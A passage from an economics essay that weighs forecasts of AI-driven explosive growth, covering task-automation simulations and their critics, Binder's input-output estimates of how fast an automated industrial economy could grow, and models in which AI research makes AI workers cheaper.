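With x at 1.7% and total growth of 3%, this comes to about 1. With half the measured automation, it falls to 0.57 and long-run growth is 1.3% a year, slower than today. This is only a rough check, since a full recalculation would change other inputs too, but it shows that doubt about ChatGPT's estimates affects the forecast as much as the account of the past.

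The revisions also indicate how firm the results are. In January, machines' lead was at least 5 points, and stopping automation in 1950 removed essentially all later TFP growth. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, reported that explosive growth would arrive with a delay of 75 years. The faster simulation appeared in March and reached 9.6% by 2040. By May, Jones's slides showed it starting at 4.7% and reaching 13% by 2040.

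### Is there a hardest task?

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) approach the pace of automation by ranking human tasks by complexity and assuming that technology can handle ever more complex ones. The outcome then depends on whether the complexity of what people can do has an upper limit.

If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines can eventually do even the hardest task, and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if machines take over work faster than investors add the capital needed to keep displaced workers productive.

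Some invented numbers show why the limit is hard to detect in advance. Suppose the complexity that machines can handle grows by 20% a year, and that each time it doubles, the number of tasks still too complex for them halves. If task complexity has no limit, machines take over about 17% of the remaining tasks every year and never finish. Now suppose that no human task is more than 100 times as complex as what machines can handle today.

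| Years from now | Human tasks left, no upper limit | Human tasks left, with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 15% |
| 20 | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 26 | 0.9% | none |

The economies with and without a hardest task are nearly indistinguishable for two decades, like the variants in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation. We therefore cannot tell from past automation whether a hardest task exists. Jones and Tonetti simulate both possibilities, which seems the right approach. The main difference from Korinek and Suh's model is that Jones and Tonetti's machines take over a task only when they are cheaper than people at it, so rising wages also push automation forward. Korinek and Suh pay more attention to how wages change as automation proceeds.

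### The automation rate as an input

Readers who doubt these simulations can assume a different pace of automation. If the labour share stays steady and people don't improve at their tasks, income per person grows by x/(1−σ) a year, as in the earlier formula for tasks that shrink towards zero.

| Remaining human tasks automated per year | Years until people do half as many tasks | Growth if σ = 0.3 | Growth if σ = 0.5 |
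|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half the measured rate) | 82 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 41 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| 4.2% (computer industry, 1987–2017) | 17 | 6% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 7 | 14% | 20% |
| 21% | 3 | 30% | 42% |

Explosive growth requires automation about twelve times as fast as in the American economy since 1950. The pace in private business has slowed slightly since 2000, but nearly all of this evidence predates modern AI.

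AI's abilities are certainly growing faster than any rate in the table. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a software task a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. Length here means the time a person would need. It rose from 11 minutes in June 2024 to 12 hours in mid-2026. (Jones finished the essay before going on leave from Stanford on 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic.)

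Nobody has a reliable way to convert such figures into an automation rate. A firm can't dismiss the person who does a task if the machine fails half the time, and many tasks have nothing to do with software. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars. Vehicles drove themselves across the desert in a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, and more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, adds that slow change in organisations and politics can also be a weak link.

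### What the critics dispute

Coey accepts the paper as a measure of past automation but doubts that it can persuade anyone who expects AI to be different. The critique dates from 11 March 2026, before Jones and Tonetti added the faster simulation.

Coey first objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so a new idea makes machines better at every task by the same percentage. Real inventors can aim at the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough is worth most. Jones and Tonetti could answer that firms have always had an incentive to do this, so the measured 1.7% a year already includes the efforts of everyone who tried to get rich by automating expensive work. This is a good answer for the past, but it is weaker for a technology that can learn many different tasks, because redirecting research may become much easier.

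Because the model has a single stock of ideas, it also cannot represent AI that improves AI. Research is automated at the same pace as everything else, so the feedback from AI research to better AI researchers never outpaces automation in the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti have no good way to address this within their present model, and the omission matters most if AI turns out to be unusually good at research.

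Another objection, from Coey, is that parameters estimated from forty or more years of data may not hold once AI arrives. For example, AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would lower β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The simulations set β to 3. Since Φ is inversely proportional to β, lowering β to 2.85 would raise Φ from 0.95 to 1, making growth in the cautious scenario eventually explosive. The next few decades would look almost the same, however, because growth speeds up very slowly when Φ is near 1. AI would have to alter the parameters much more than that to change the forecast for 2040.

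The faster simulation partly addresses the same objection by letting the whole economy automate at more than twice the historical pace. But the computer industry's data end in 2017, so even this scenario describes an industry from before modern AI. Jones and Tonetti call their two simulations extremes and expect reality to fall between them. The slow one is a reasonable lower case, but the fast one is a poor upper limit. If machines took over half of the remaining human tasks within ten years, the automation rate would be about 7% a year, well above the simulation's 4%.

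Coey would also add digital workers to the model as a third input, alongside people and machines. This would change less than it seems to, because AI workers are already a form of capital in Jones and Tonetti's framework. Investors can buy more of them, and the tasks they do count as automated. Treating digital workers separately would matter if they improved faster than other machines or could move between tasks more easily. Another suggestion is to let people and machines work together on the same task. Better tools would then make people more productive even at the bottlenecks, and growth would be faster than in a model where machines either replace a worker completely or don't help at all.

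In a July 2026 post, the blogger behind Bayesian Investor objects mainly to the timing. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the faster simulation, and predicts that by about 2030, AI and general-purpose robots will outperform people at every task that growth requires, including rewiring old buildings. The blogger reads Jones's slower scenario as putting machines with general human abilities in the 2040s or later.

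The blogger attributes Jones's slow growth almost entirely to a low σ, but the automation rate matters more. The post assumes a σ of 0.2 and automation of about 2% a year, which gives growth of 2.5%. Raising σ to 0.5 would increase growth only to 4%, while raising automation to 10% a year, with σ still at 0.2, would increase it to 12.5%. The post is stronger on how soon general-purpose robots will arrive. It cites AI's rapid improvement on computer-based tests such as METR's, and argues that robot software can now learn much as people do and that the remaining obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering.

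Jones and Tonetti can reply that progress on software tasks is weak evidence of progress with hands, motors and building sites. The blogger's argument depends on that progress carrying over to physical work within about four years, and the post is more confident about this than its evidence justifies.

Even full automation by 2030 would not guarantee 30% growth by 2040. Once machines can do everything, growth depends on the price of an AI worker, as in the baseline calculation. For the example economy to reach 30%, an AI worker with a robot body would have to become more than ten times cheaper than it is today, and the blogger's forecast leaves about a decade for that. The blogger expects weak links to remain after 2030, but mostly in areas such as energy supply, where more human labour would not help.

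## Factories, energy and raw materials

An economy that never ran out of workers would still have to build everything those workers use. Robots require factories, factories need steel and electricity, and steel mills and power stations need machinery from other factories. The baseline calculation treated all of this as one kind of capital that investors could buy at a fixed price. To estimate how fast this capital could grow, economists have to trace what each industry needs from the others.

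### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy's physical capital can reproduce itself if people reinvest all output. For example, suppose an economy has two industries, one making machines and the other making electricity. Both use the same kind of machine, and robots do all the work for free. Each factory machine makes one new machine a year, using the electricity from one machine in a power station. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

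An economy with 200 machines does best to put 100 in factories and 100 in power stations. It then makes 100 new machines a year. Twenty of them replace worn-out ones, and the other 80 increase the stock by 40%. If the economy splits the extra machines evenly between the two industries, it can grow by 40% again the next year. In general,

growth = 1 / (machines in use for each new machine made per year) − wear

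which here is 1/2 − 10%, or 40%.

If fuel became harder to reach and power stations needed twice as many machines, it would take three machines to make one a year, and growth would fall to 23%. Growth is also slower when machines are badly divided between factories and power stations. With 60 in factories and 140 in power stations, the economy makes only 60 machines in the first year and grows by 20%. If all 60 new machines go to factories, growth rises to 38% in the second year.

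A factory makes nothing without electricity, so factories and electricity are perfect complements, a stricter assumption than the elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3 in the task model. Growth still continues because the economy can make more of both, and a scarce input stops growth only if nobody can produce more of it.

### American industry in 398 sectors

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) does this calculation for the United States. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, published the study as a series of posts. It uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Binder used 398 sectors from the latest detailed tables, which cover 2017. He added data on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has and how fast they wear out, then solved for the mix of industries that grows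 fastest. The calculation assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, except that robots and computers replace all the workers.

These replacements are cheap in the study's central case. A robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, so it does the work of about four full-time employees. A server with eight chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and can replace about 130 employees if 10^15 operations a second are enough to match a human brain. Replacing one manual worker therefore costs $7,500 for the robot and $3,300 for computing. This is less than most of the prices in the baseline calculation, so Binder also tried costs ten times as high.

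The other important assumption is how many hours a week the existing factories run. "Emergency" use in the table means running all plants day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, with realistic pauses for maintenance and cooling. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.79 means growth of 120% in a year.

| Plant use | Rate, free labour | Rate, central costs | Rate, tenfold costs | Years to double, central costs | Years to double, tenfold costs |
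|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As surveyed today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Full capacity, existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Even the slowest of these cases, with expensive robots and today's working hours, grows by 39% a year.

The example economy would grow much more slowly. If its labour were free and it reinvested all its output, its capital of 300 would produce 100 a year, so it would grow at a rate of 0.33 a year, or 0.28 after wear. Binder's rates are higher largely because the fastest-growing economy doesn't build houses, shops or other consumer goods. That economy devotes 19.5% of its output to construction and 17.1% to machinery, compared with 4.7% and 1.1% in the United States today. Robots make up 1.4% of its output and data centres 0.5%.

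Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter article for general readers, concludes from this that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. But in his own table, the increase cuts the growth rate by 45% at the highest level of plant use and by about 40% at every other level. Growth would still be explosive, but its rate would depend on the price of an AI worker.

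### Ore, oil and electricity

Rapid growth would force miners to dig deeper and work poorer deposits. Binder tested the effect by raising the capital that mines and wells need for each unit of output. This is the same change as doubling the machines in power stations in the two-industry example.

| Change to the central case, at emergency plant use | Rate | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 |
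| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need 10 times the capital | 0.77 | 0.9 |
| Oil and gas need 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| All mining and drilling needs 10 times the capital | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| Solar power with four-hour batteries replaces fossil fuels | 0.45 | 1.5 |

Metals make little difference because mining them uses a small part of the economy's capital. Iron, the most important metal, is plentiful. Copper is the most likely to run short. Miners extracted copper from ore containing about 2% copper in 1900 and now use ore containing about 0.5%. An economy ten times as large would need ore with roughly 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, the copper no longer forms separate grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though motors and transformers would be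 somewhat larger.

Oil is a more serious problem. The world has already used about half of what it can recover, and Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. At the rates in the table, that growth would take two or three years. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

An economy in this position would have to electrify. Binder's overall estimate allows for poorer ores and the switch to clean power by doubling the capital requirements of mining and drilling, which lowers the rate only to 0.70. This allowance is too small, since his separate tests of nuclear and solar power give rates of 0.50 and 0.45. The solar figure is optimistic because it assumes four hours of storage, which will not carry a grid through the night. The shorter article's estimate is more cautious, with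 the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than to one.

### Inputs in fixed supply

Miners can at least get more copper by spending more on machines. Nobody can make more land, or more sunlight. Trammell and Korinek ask what a fixed input of this kind does to growth. Let K stand for everything that people can build, including AI workers, and N for the fixed resource. If q is the resource's share of income, output is

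Y = A × K^(1−q) × N^q

N doesn't grow and the exponent on K is below 1, so the arithmetic is the same as for the parallelization penalty. The long-run growth rate is

g = TFP growth / q

If natural resources are the fixed input and receive 5% of income, technical progress of 1% a year supports growth of 20% a year. If the fixed input is human labour, which receives 60% of income in the example economy, the same progress supports growth of only about 1.7%. Replacing labour with something people can build therefore multiplies long-run growth by twelve, even though the supply of natural resources stays fixed.

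The fixed resource also slows growth only gradually. If its share is 5%, a tenfold increase in K lowers output per unit of K by only 11%, and a thousandfold increase lowers it by 29%. Without technical progress, growth would eventually stop, but the economy could become many times larger first.

All this depends on the resource's share staying at 5%, which happens only if the elasticity of substitution between the resource and all other inputs is exactly 1. If the elasticity is lower, the share rises as other inputs become plentiful, and output has an upper limit, given by the formula for partial automation.

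| σ between the resource and other inputs | Highest possible output (today = 1) | Resource's share of income once output has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | output never doubles |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 8,000 | 6% |
| 1 | no limit | 5% |

This limit rises only as fast as technology improves. With any elasticity below 1, technical progress of 1% a year eventually supports growth of only 1% a year, rather than 20%. This holds however small the resource's share was at the start.

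Trammell and Korinek think natural resources are unlikely to impose a hard limit on growth in the foreseeable future, since they account for less than 5% of income and that share isn't noticeably rising. This is reassuring about ordinary growth, but it is weaker evidence about an economy that doubles every year or two. People have kept resources cheap by finding new deposits and using materials more carefully, and in such an economy they would have to do both far faster.

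The physical limit is easier to estimate for energy. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If the economy could capture 5% of that sunlight, it could use at least 250 times as much energy as today. Without gains in efficiency, an economy that doubled every year would reach that level in eight years, and one that grew 30% a year would reach it in 21. Sunlight could therefore support explosive growth briefly, but not for a century.

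### Construction delays

A new factory produces nothing until it is finished, and delays cost more in a fast-growing economy. If output doubles every ten months, a company that spends two years building a plant gives up more growth than it would in an economy that expands by 3% a year. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with a single industry. If capital would grow at rate r without any delay, and new capital takes d years to start working, the growth rate g satisfies

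g = r × e^(−g × d)

Setting r to 0.79 shows how much a delay on every investment would matter.

| Delay on all new capital | Rate | Growth over twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 120% |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 63% |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 45% |
| 3 years | 0.31 | 36% |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 27% |

Delays also reduce the benefit of better production methods. With a one-year delay, raising r from 0.79 to 2 increases the growth rate only from 0.49 to 0.85.

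For the full set of industries, Binder used separate delays for buildings and equipment. Most factories take one or two years to build, but Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days, and robot crews could work through the night. Since builders spend the money gradually, the average dollar is spent about half the construction time before the factory is finished. With delays of six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment, the rate falls from 0.79 to 0.66. A two-year delay for buildings would lower it to 0.48.

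Binder argues that no combination of resource limits and construction delays can reduce a fully automated economy's growth to a few per cent a year. Combining his less favourable cases roughly confirms this. With robots and computing at ten times the central cost, a solar grid, short delays, and people consuming half of output, the economy grows by about 13% a year. That is several times faster than today, but less than half the usual threshold for explosive growth. Binder's results are stronger evidence for a large acceleration than for annual doubling.

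Part 3 covers changes that could speed up growth. Companies with no human workers could drop offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. They could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since in an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the economy for most of its life. Some old methods would become attractive again. The highest growth rate that American production methods allow has more than halved since 1947, because industry kept replacing workers with machinery and now needs more capital for each unit of output. If robots are cheap, it may be better to build steel mills as they were in 1947, with little machinery and robots doing the jobs of the many workers.

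Together these changes give growth rates between 1 and 2 a year, or doubling every four to eight months. This estimate is less reliable than the earlier ones, partly because the limits on how cheaply each type of equipment could be built are engineering guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and are not based on measurements.

### Starting from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has the wrong mix, with too many shops and houses and too few machine-tool factories, like the two-industry economy with most of its machines in power stations. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long it would take to reach the right mix if a planner invested in the best possible order while keeping everyone's consumption at its present level.

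Machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Energy is the slowest essential industry to double, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital to expand. Binder therefore uses energy output to represent the size of the economy.

| Case | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Today's plant use | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Emergency plant use | 2.4 | 3.8 |
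| Emergency use, half-year delays, half of output saved | 4.3 | 6.6 |

In the last and most realistic case, energy output grows by about 17% a year until the first doubling, then by 35% a year until the second. By this measure, growth would not become explosive until more than four years after full automation. If people saved only 30% of output and new capital took a year to start working, the first doubling would take 6.7 years. Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because people still need most of those buildings and a house contains little that a factory can use.

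These times assume that machines can do all the work from the first day and that investors make no mistakes, so a real economy would probably take longer. But a slow start adds fairly little delay. In a simpler version of the model, investors put a share of GDP into a separate automated sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. The economy doubles in about five years if they put in 13% of GDP a year, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1%. Going from 13% to 0.1% takes about seven halvings, and each halving adds roughly one doubling time of the automated sector.

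Investment in AI has risen quickly so far. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and were forecast to spend roughly twice as much in 2026. The 2025 figure equals about 1.3% of American GDP, far below the 13% in Binder's example.

### Robots that build robots

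Physical output could rise before robots are good enough to replace people. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide this growth into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human manual workers, for example by watching through a phone's camera and advising on each step. In the second, robots replace those workers and build more robots. In the third, molecular-scale machines do the building.

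Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive by matching today's best workers, better-run companies would triple output, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. The tripling is doubtful because it treats most of the gap between average and top companies as something AI could close, but a company can also be ahead because of its location or the prices it can charge. Binder attributes only about a third of the gap between factories to management, research, computing and education, which AI could plausibly replace. The best tenth of American plants produce at least roughly 50% more than average from the same inputs, so his adjustment is far smaller than a tripling. Doubling the number of manual workers would not double output either, unless their equipment also doubled.

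For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how soon robots could double in number, using two methods:

1. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less.
2. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would earn $240,000, enough to pay for a $100,000 robot in five months. At that pace, however, companies would need new factories within weeks, and would have to recover their cost in months instead of ten years. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one or two years, and free AI labour in design and management brings it back to about one.

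The note's main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, while its appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The longer estimate fits recent experience better. The world's stock of industrial robots took six years to double most recently, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two years per doubling when demand was strong.

Binder cites the yearly doubling as agreeing with his own result, but the two estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method, which is a one-industry version of the von Neumann calculation.

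Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In related industries, costs typically halve after production has doubled between one and five times, and robots that cost half as much can multiply twice as fast. If halving the cost takes three doublings, and the number of robots initially doubles once a year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. If this continued indefinitely, there would be infinitely many robots within six years, so the acceleration has to stop at some point. Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for the limit. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson discusses the case for an economy that doubles every week. But animals grow from food that is already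 rich in energy and complex molecules, while robots need purified metals and finished chips, so the comparison is weak evidence about what factories can do.

### Chips, power equipment and permits

All these estimates count production time, which is often much shorter than the customer's wait. A power transformer takes about three months to build, but buyers face a backlog of several years, and there are similar queues for turbines and aircraft. Part 3 uses the three-month figure, which is defensible for a maximum growth rate because queues shrink once companies build more transformer factories. It is a poor guide to the first few years, when a company connecting a data centre or robot factory to the grid needs a transformer from an existing factory. Most of the delays in Binder's transition model are shorter than the current wait for a transformer.

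Chip production is a harder case. In the discussion of the study, a reader suggested that doubling advanced chip output every year might be the main obstacle to fast expansion. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long lead times. He also said he had not examined the question in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

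A specific reason to suspect this is that the tables list purchases for 398 sectors, but the data on capital cover only about 70 broader industries. The study therefore assumes that a chip plant needs as much capital per dollar of sales as the electronics industry as a whole. The case with tenfold costs suggests that correcting this would slow long-run growth without stopping it. It doesn't show how soon manufacturers could build the first few rounds of additional plants, each with equipment from a few specialised suppliers.

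Recent growth in computing is encouraging on this point but hard to interpret. Li measured a 2.6-fold increase in raw AI computing capacity over one year, which is faster than the economy grows in Binder's central case at emergency plant use. But part of such an increase can come from better chip designs or from existing plants switching to AI chips, neither of which requires new plants. An economy that doubled every year would also need more of the ordinary chips that go into cars, machine tools and robots.

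A predictable two-year wait for a permit slows growth less than two extra years of construction, because builders can apply years ahead and have spent little money when they are waiting. A limit on the number of permits is worse, because it fixes the supply of land, power connections or mining rights. For example, one area of the Pacific floor holds more nickel and cobalt than all known reserves on land, but as of 2025 nobody had mined it commercially, mainly because the international regulator had not finished its rules.

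Binder's study leaves most of this out. Part 1 uses the delays of quick construction projects, and Part 3 removes all regulatory time from its fast scenario, so neither tests the effect of heavy regulation. Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder nevertheless describes annual doubling as the result "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation".

Binder separately argues that regulation could slow an industrial expansion but not prevent it. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to the next. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed to a ban, every other country would have to comply as well, while the reward for breaking it kept growing. Some historical evidence supports this. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by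 banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints.

The argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a long delay. Governments can act quickly when they want to. In 2026 the United States imposed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. An automated economy would be easier to restrict at the start than later, because it would at first depend on large data centres, grid connections and a few suppliers of chip-making equipment. A five-year delay would hardly change a forecast for 2100, but it could determine whether growth reaches 30% by 2040.

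## When the copies do the research

Most of the calculations so far took technical progress as given. They assumed, for example, that TFP grew by 1% a year whether the economy had a hundred AI workers or a billion. But some of the copies could do research. More output would then pay for more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. How much this loop raises growth depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

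### Ideas get harder to find

Economists describe research with an equation for producing ideas:

growth rate of A = ν × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, measured as TFP, R is research effort (the number of researchers, human or AI), and ν is a constant. The parallelization penalty λ now applies to researchers, some of whom duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as technology advances. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays fixed, growth keeps slowing.

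Growth stays steady only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

Economists can therefore estimate β by comparing the two growth rates. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for a range of industries, products and firms, and found research effort rising and research productivity falling everywhere they looked. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. Sustaining it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With continuous compounding, research effort grew by 7% a year over about 40 years, while chip density grew by 35% a year. Dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2.

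For the American economy as a whole, β is about 3.1, so research effort has to grow by 3.1% a year to raise TFP by 1% a year. Each time the technology level doubles, the whole economy needs 8.6 times as many researchers to keep improving at the same rate, while chip design needs only 15% more.

Both estimates assume that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, the same data would imply a β half as large, and the ratio λ/β would still be 0.32 for the whole economy. The ratio therefore already accounts for duplication among human researchers. It would be too high for AI researchers if copies of one model duplicate each other's work more than people do, which is plausible given how often models reused existing ideas in Epoch AI's tests.

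### When output pays for research

Erdil and Besiroglu combine the idea equation with a simple production function:

Y = A × K^b

K stands for everything people can build, including AI workers. The return to these accumulable inputs, b, is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%. In the baseline calculation, b was 1. With a parallelization penalty of 0.8 in production, b was 0.88.

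Suppose that investors and research funders each spend a constant share of output, and that output rises by 1%. K then rises by 1% too, which adds b% to output. Research effort also rises by 1%, which eventually adds λ/β% to technology and the same to output. The original 1% has produced a further b + λ/β%. If that is more than 1%, every round of the loop is bigger than the last, so growth is superexponential when

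λ/β + b > 1

With λ/β at 0.32, b has to exceed 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that growth models that include research generally predict superexponential growth once AI can substitute for workers, even if doubling all physical inputs falls well short of doubling output.

In the earlier case, with b at 0.88 and steady technical progress of 1% a year, growth settled at about 8%. If the copies also do the research, the sum is 1.2 and growth keeps rising. A fixed natural resource that receives 5% of income leaves b at 0.95, which is also enough for growth to keep rising. But if the elasticity of substitution between the resource and everything else is below 1, b falls as the economy expands and could eventually drop below 0.68.

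Superexponential growth can be slow for a long time. Suppose TFP in the example economy initially grows by 1% a year, AI workers do all the work at a constant price, and research effort rises in line with output.

| Price of an AI worker (years of a person's output) | Years until growth reaches 30%, steady 1% technical progress | Years until growth reaches 30%, research grows with output |
|---|---|---|
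| 1 | 165 | 77 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 8 |

Research shortens the wait by more than half, but the price of an AI worker makes an even bigger difference.

### When more people meant more ideas

The same condition applies to the loop between population and ideas that ran until the demographic transition. In that loop, labour was an input that could accumulate, and land was the main fixed one. If λ/β is 0.32, growth speeds up as long as land receives less than 32% of income. The economist Michael Kremer tested this idea in 1993. His model predicts that over most of history, the population should have grown at a rate proportional to its size, and the data roughly fit this prediction. Among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people also had faster technological change.

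Erdil and Besiroglu add that the theory explains why growth stopped accelerating. After the transition, research effort could grow only as fast as the population and the share of people doing research. Long-run growth should then be of the same order as population growth, which they say has historically peaked at about 3% a year.

Tom Davidson's 2021 report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* used this history to argue that AI could restart the loop. Davidson tentatively estimated a 30% chance that growth would reach 30% a year this century if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. He saw some precedent for such a tenfold rise, since growth had already risen from about 0.3% to 3% a year.

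The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones cited earlier) reviewed the report and thought 30% growth very unlikely. He agreed that growth had accelerated. If incomes had always grown at modern rates, people a few centuries ago would have been too poor to survive. But nobody knows whether growth accelerated gradually or in a single step in the nineteenth century, and the tenfold ratio depends on the ancient growth rate, which is very uncertain. If that rate was 0.03%, growth rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. History firmly shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

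Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 who had seen growth rise from 0.03% to 0.3% could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who rules out 30% growth because it sounds absurd, but it gives little reason to expect such growth. Davidson agreed that the review had made him less inclined to rely on the ratio.

Their other disagreement was about bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones pointed out that more self-driving cars don't get anyone across town faster, so large gains in transport would require new kinds of vehicle. Inventing those takes experiments as well as theories, and an AI system that needed a larger particle collider to test its ideas would have to wait years for one. Jones also calculated that unlimited productivity in half of all tasks would raise income by only 50%, while Davidson got a fourfold increase from the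 same assumption. The formula for partial automation gives Jones's figure if the elasticity of substitution is about 0.37, and Davidson's if it is about 0.67.

The exchange narrowed the disagreement between Benjamin Jones and Davidson. Jones accepted that a decade of 30% growth was more plausible than a century of it, and Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it has to last.

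### Research that makes AI workers cheaper

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an AI worker always costs the same. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two kinds of research that lower the price: better software lets each chip run more copies, and better hardware means more computing power for the same money. Let f be the share of human work in a sector that AI does, with Y for producing goods and services, S for software research, H for hardware research and A for all other research. Growth is superexponential when

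fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

We can derive the condition by increasing AI labour by 1% and following the effects. Effort in software research rises by fS%, so the software eventually becomes fS/βS% more efficient, and the same chips can run that many more copies. Hardware research works the same way. Other research raises TFP by fA/βA%. Higher TFP raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output again, so output eventually rises by 1/(1−α) times the percentage rise in TFP. The AI workers who produce goods and services raise output by fY% once the capital stock has caught up, and the extra output buys more chips. If these effects together add more than 1% to AI labour, each increase in AI labour leads to a larger one.

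Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is a special case. Suppose AI does all the general research, so that fA is 1, and software and hardware never improve. The accumulable inputs are then ordinary capital, with an exponent of α, and AI labour, with an exponent of (1−α)fY. Their sum is b, so with λ at 1, the condition 1/β + b > 1 becomes

1/β + α + (1−α)fY > 1

Subtracting α from both sides and dividing by 1−α gives fY + 1/((1−α)β) > 1, which is Davidson and colleagues' condition without the software and hardware terms. In the example economy, a b of 0.68 corresponds to AI doing about 46% of the work of producing goods and services.

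Adding software and hardware lowers the threshold substantially. The thresholds Davidson and colleagues report correspond to a β of about 1 for AI software.

| Work that AI does | β | Contribution to the sum if AI does 10% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | – | 0.10 |
| Software research | 1 | 0.10 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| All other research | 3.1 | 0.05 |

At 10% automation everywhere, the contributions add up to 0.75, and they reach 1 at 13%. If AI works only in software and hardware research, they reach 1 at 17%, and if it works only in hardware research, at 20%. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the impact of automating one in the production of goods. With the values in the table, it has five times the impact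 of automating a task in goods production and about nine times the impact of automating one in general research.

Growth also picks up well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

The low thresholds depend mostly on hardware. If β for hardware were 1, the threshold for automation everywhere would be 28%, and if chips stopped improving it would be 39%. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 0.2 comes from decades when chipmakers kept finding ways to shrink transistors, and it may not hold as they approach physical limits. Hardware researchers also need fabrication plants and test equipment, so their work may be harder to automate than software research.

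### An economy that breaks the equations in six years

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in every other sector. The terms in the condition then add up to about 1.33, and output becomes infinite within six years. As in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, some limit outside the model would constrain output before then.

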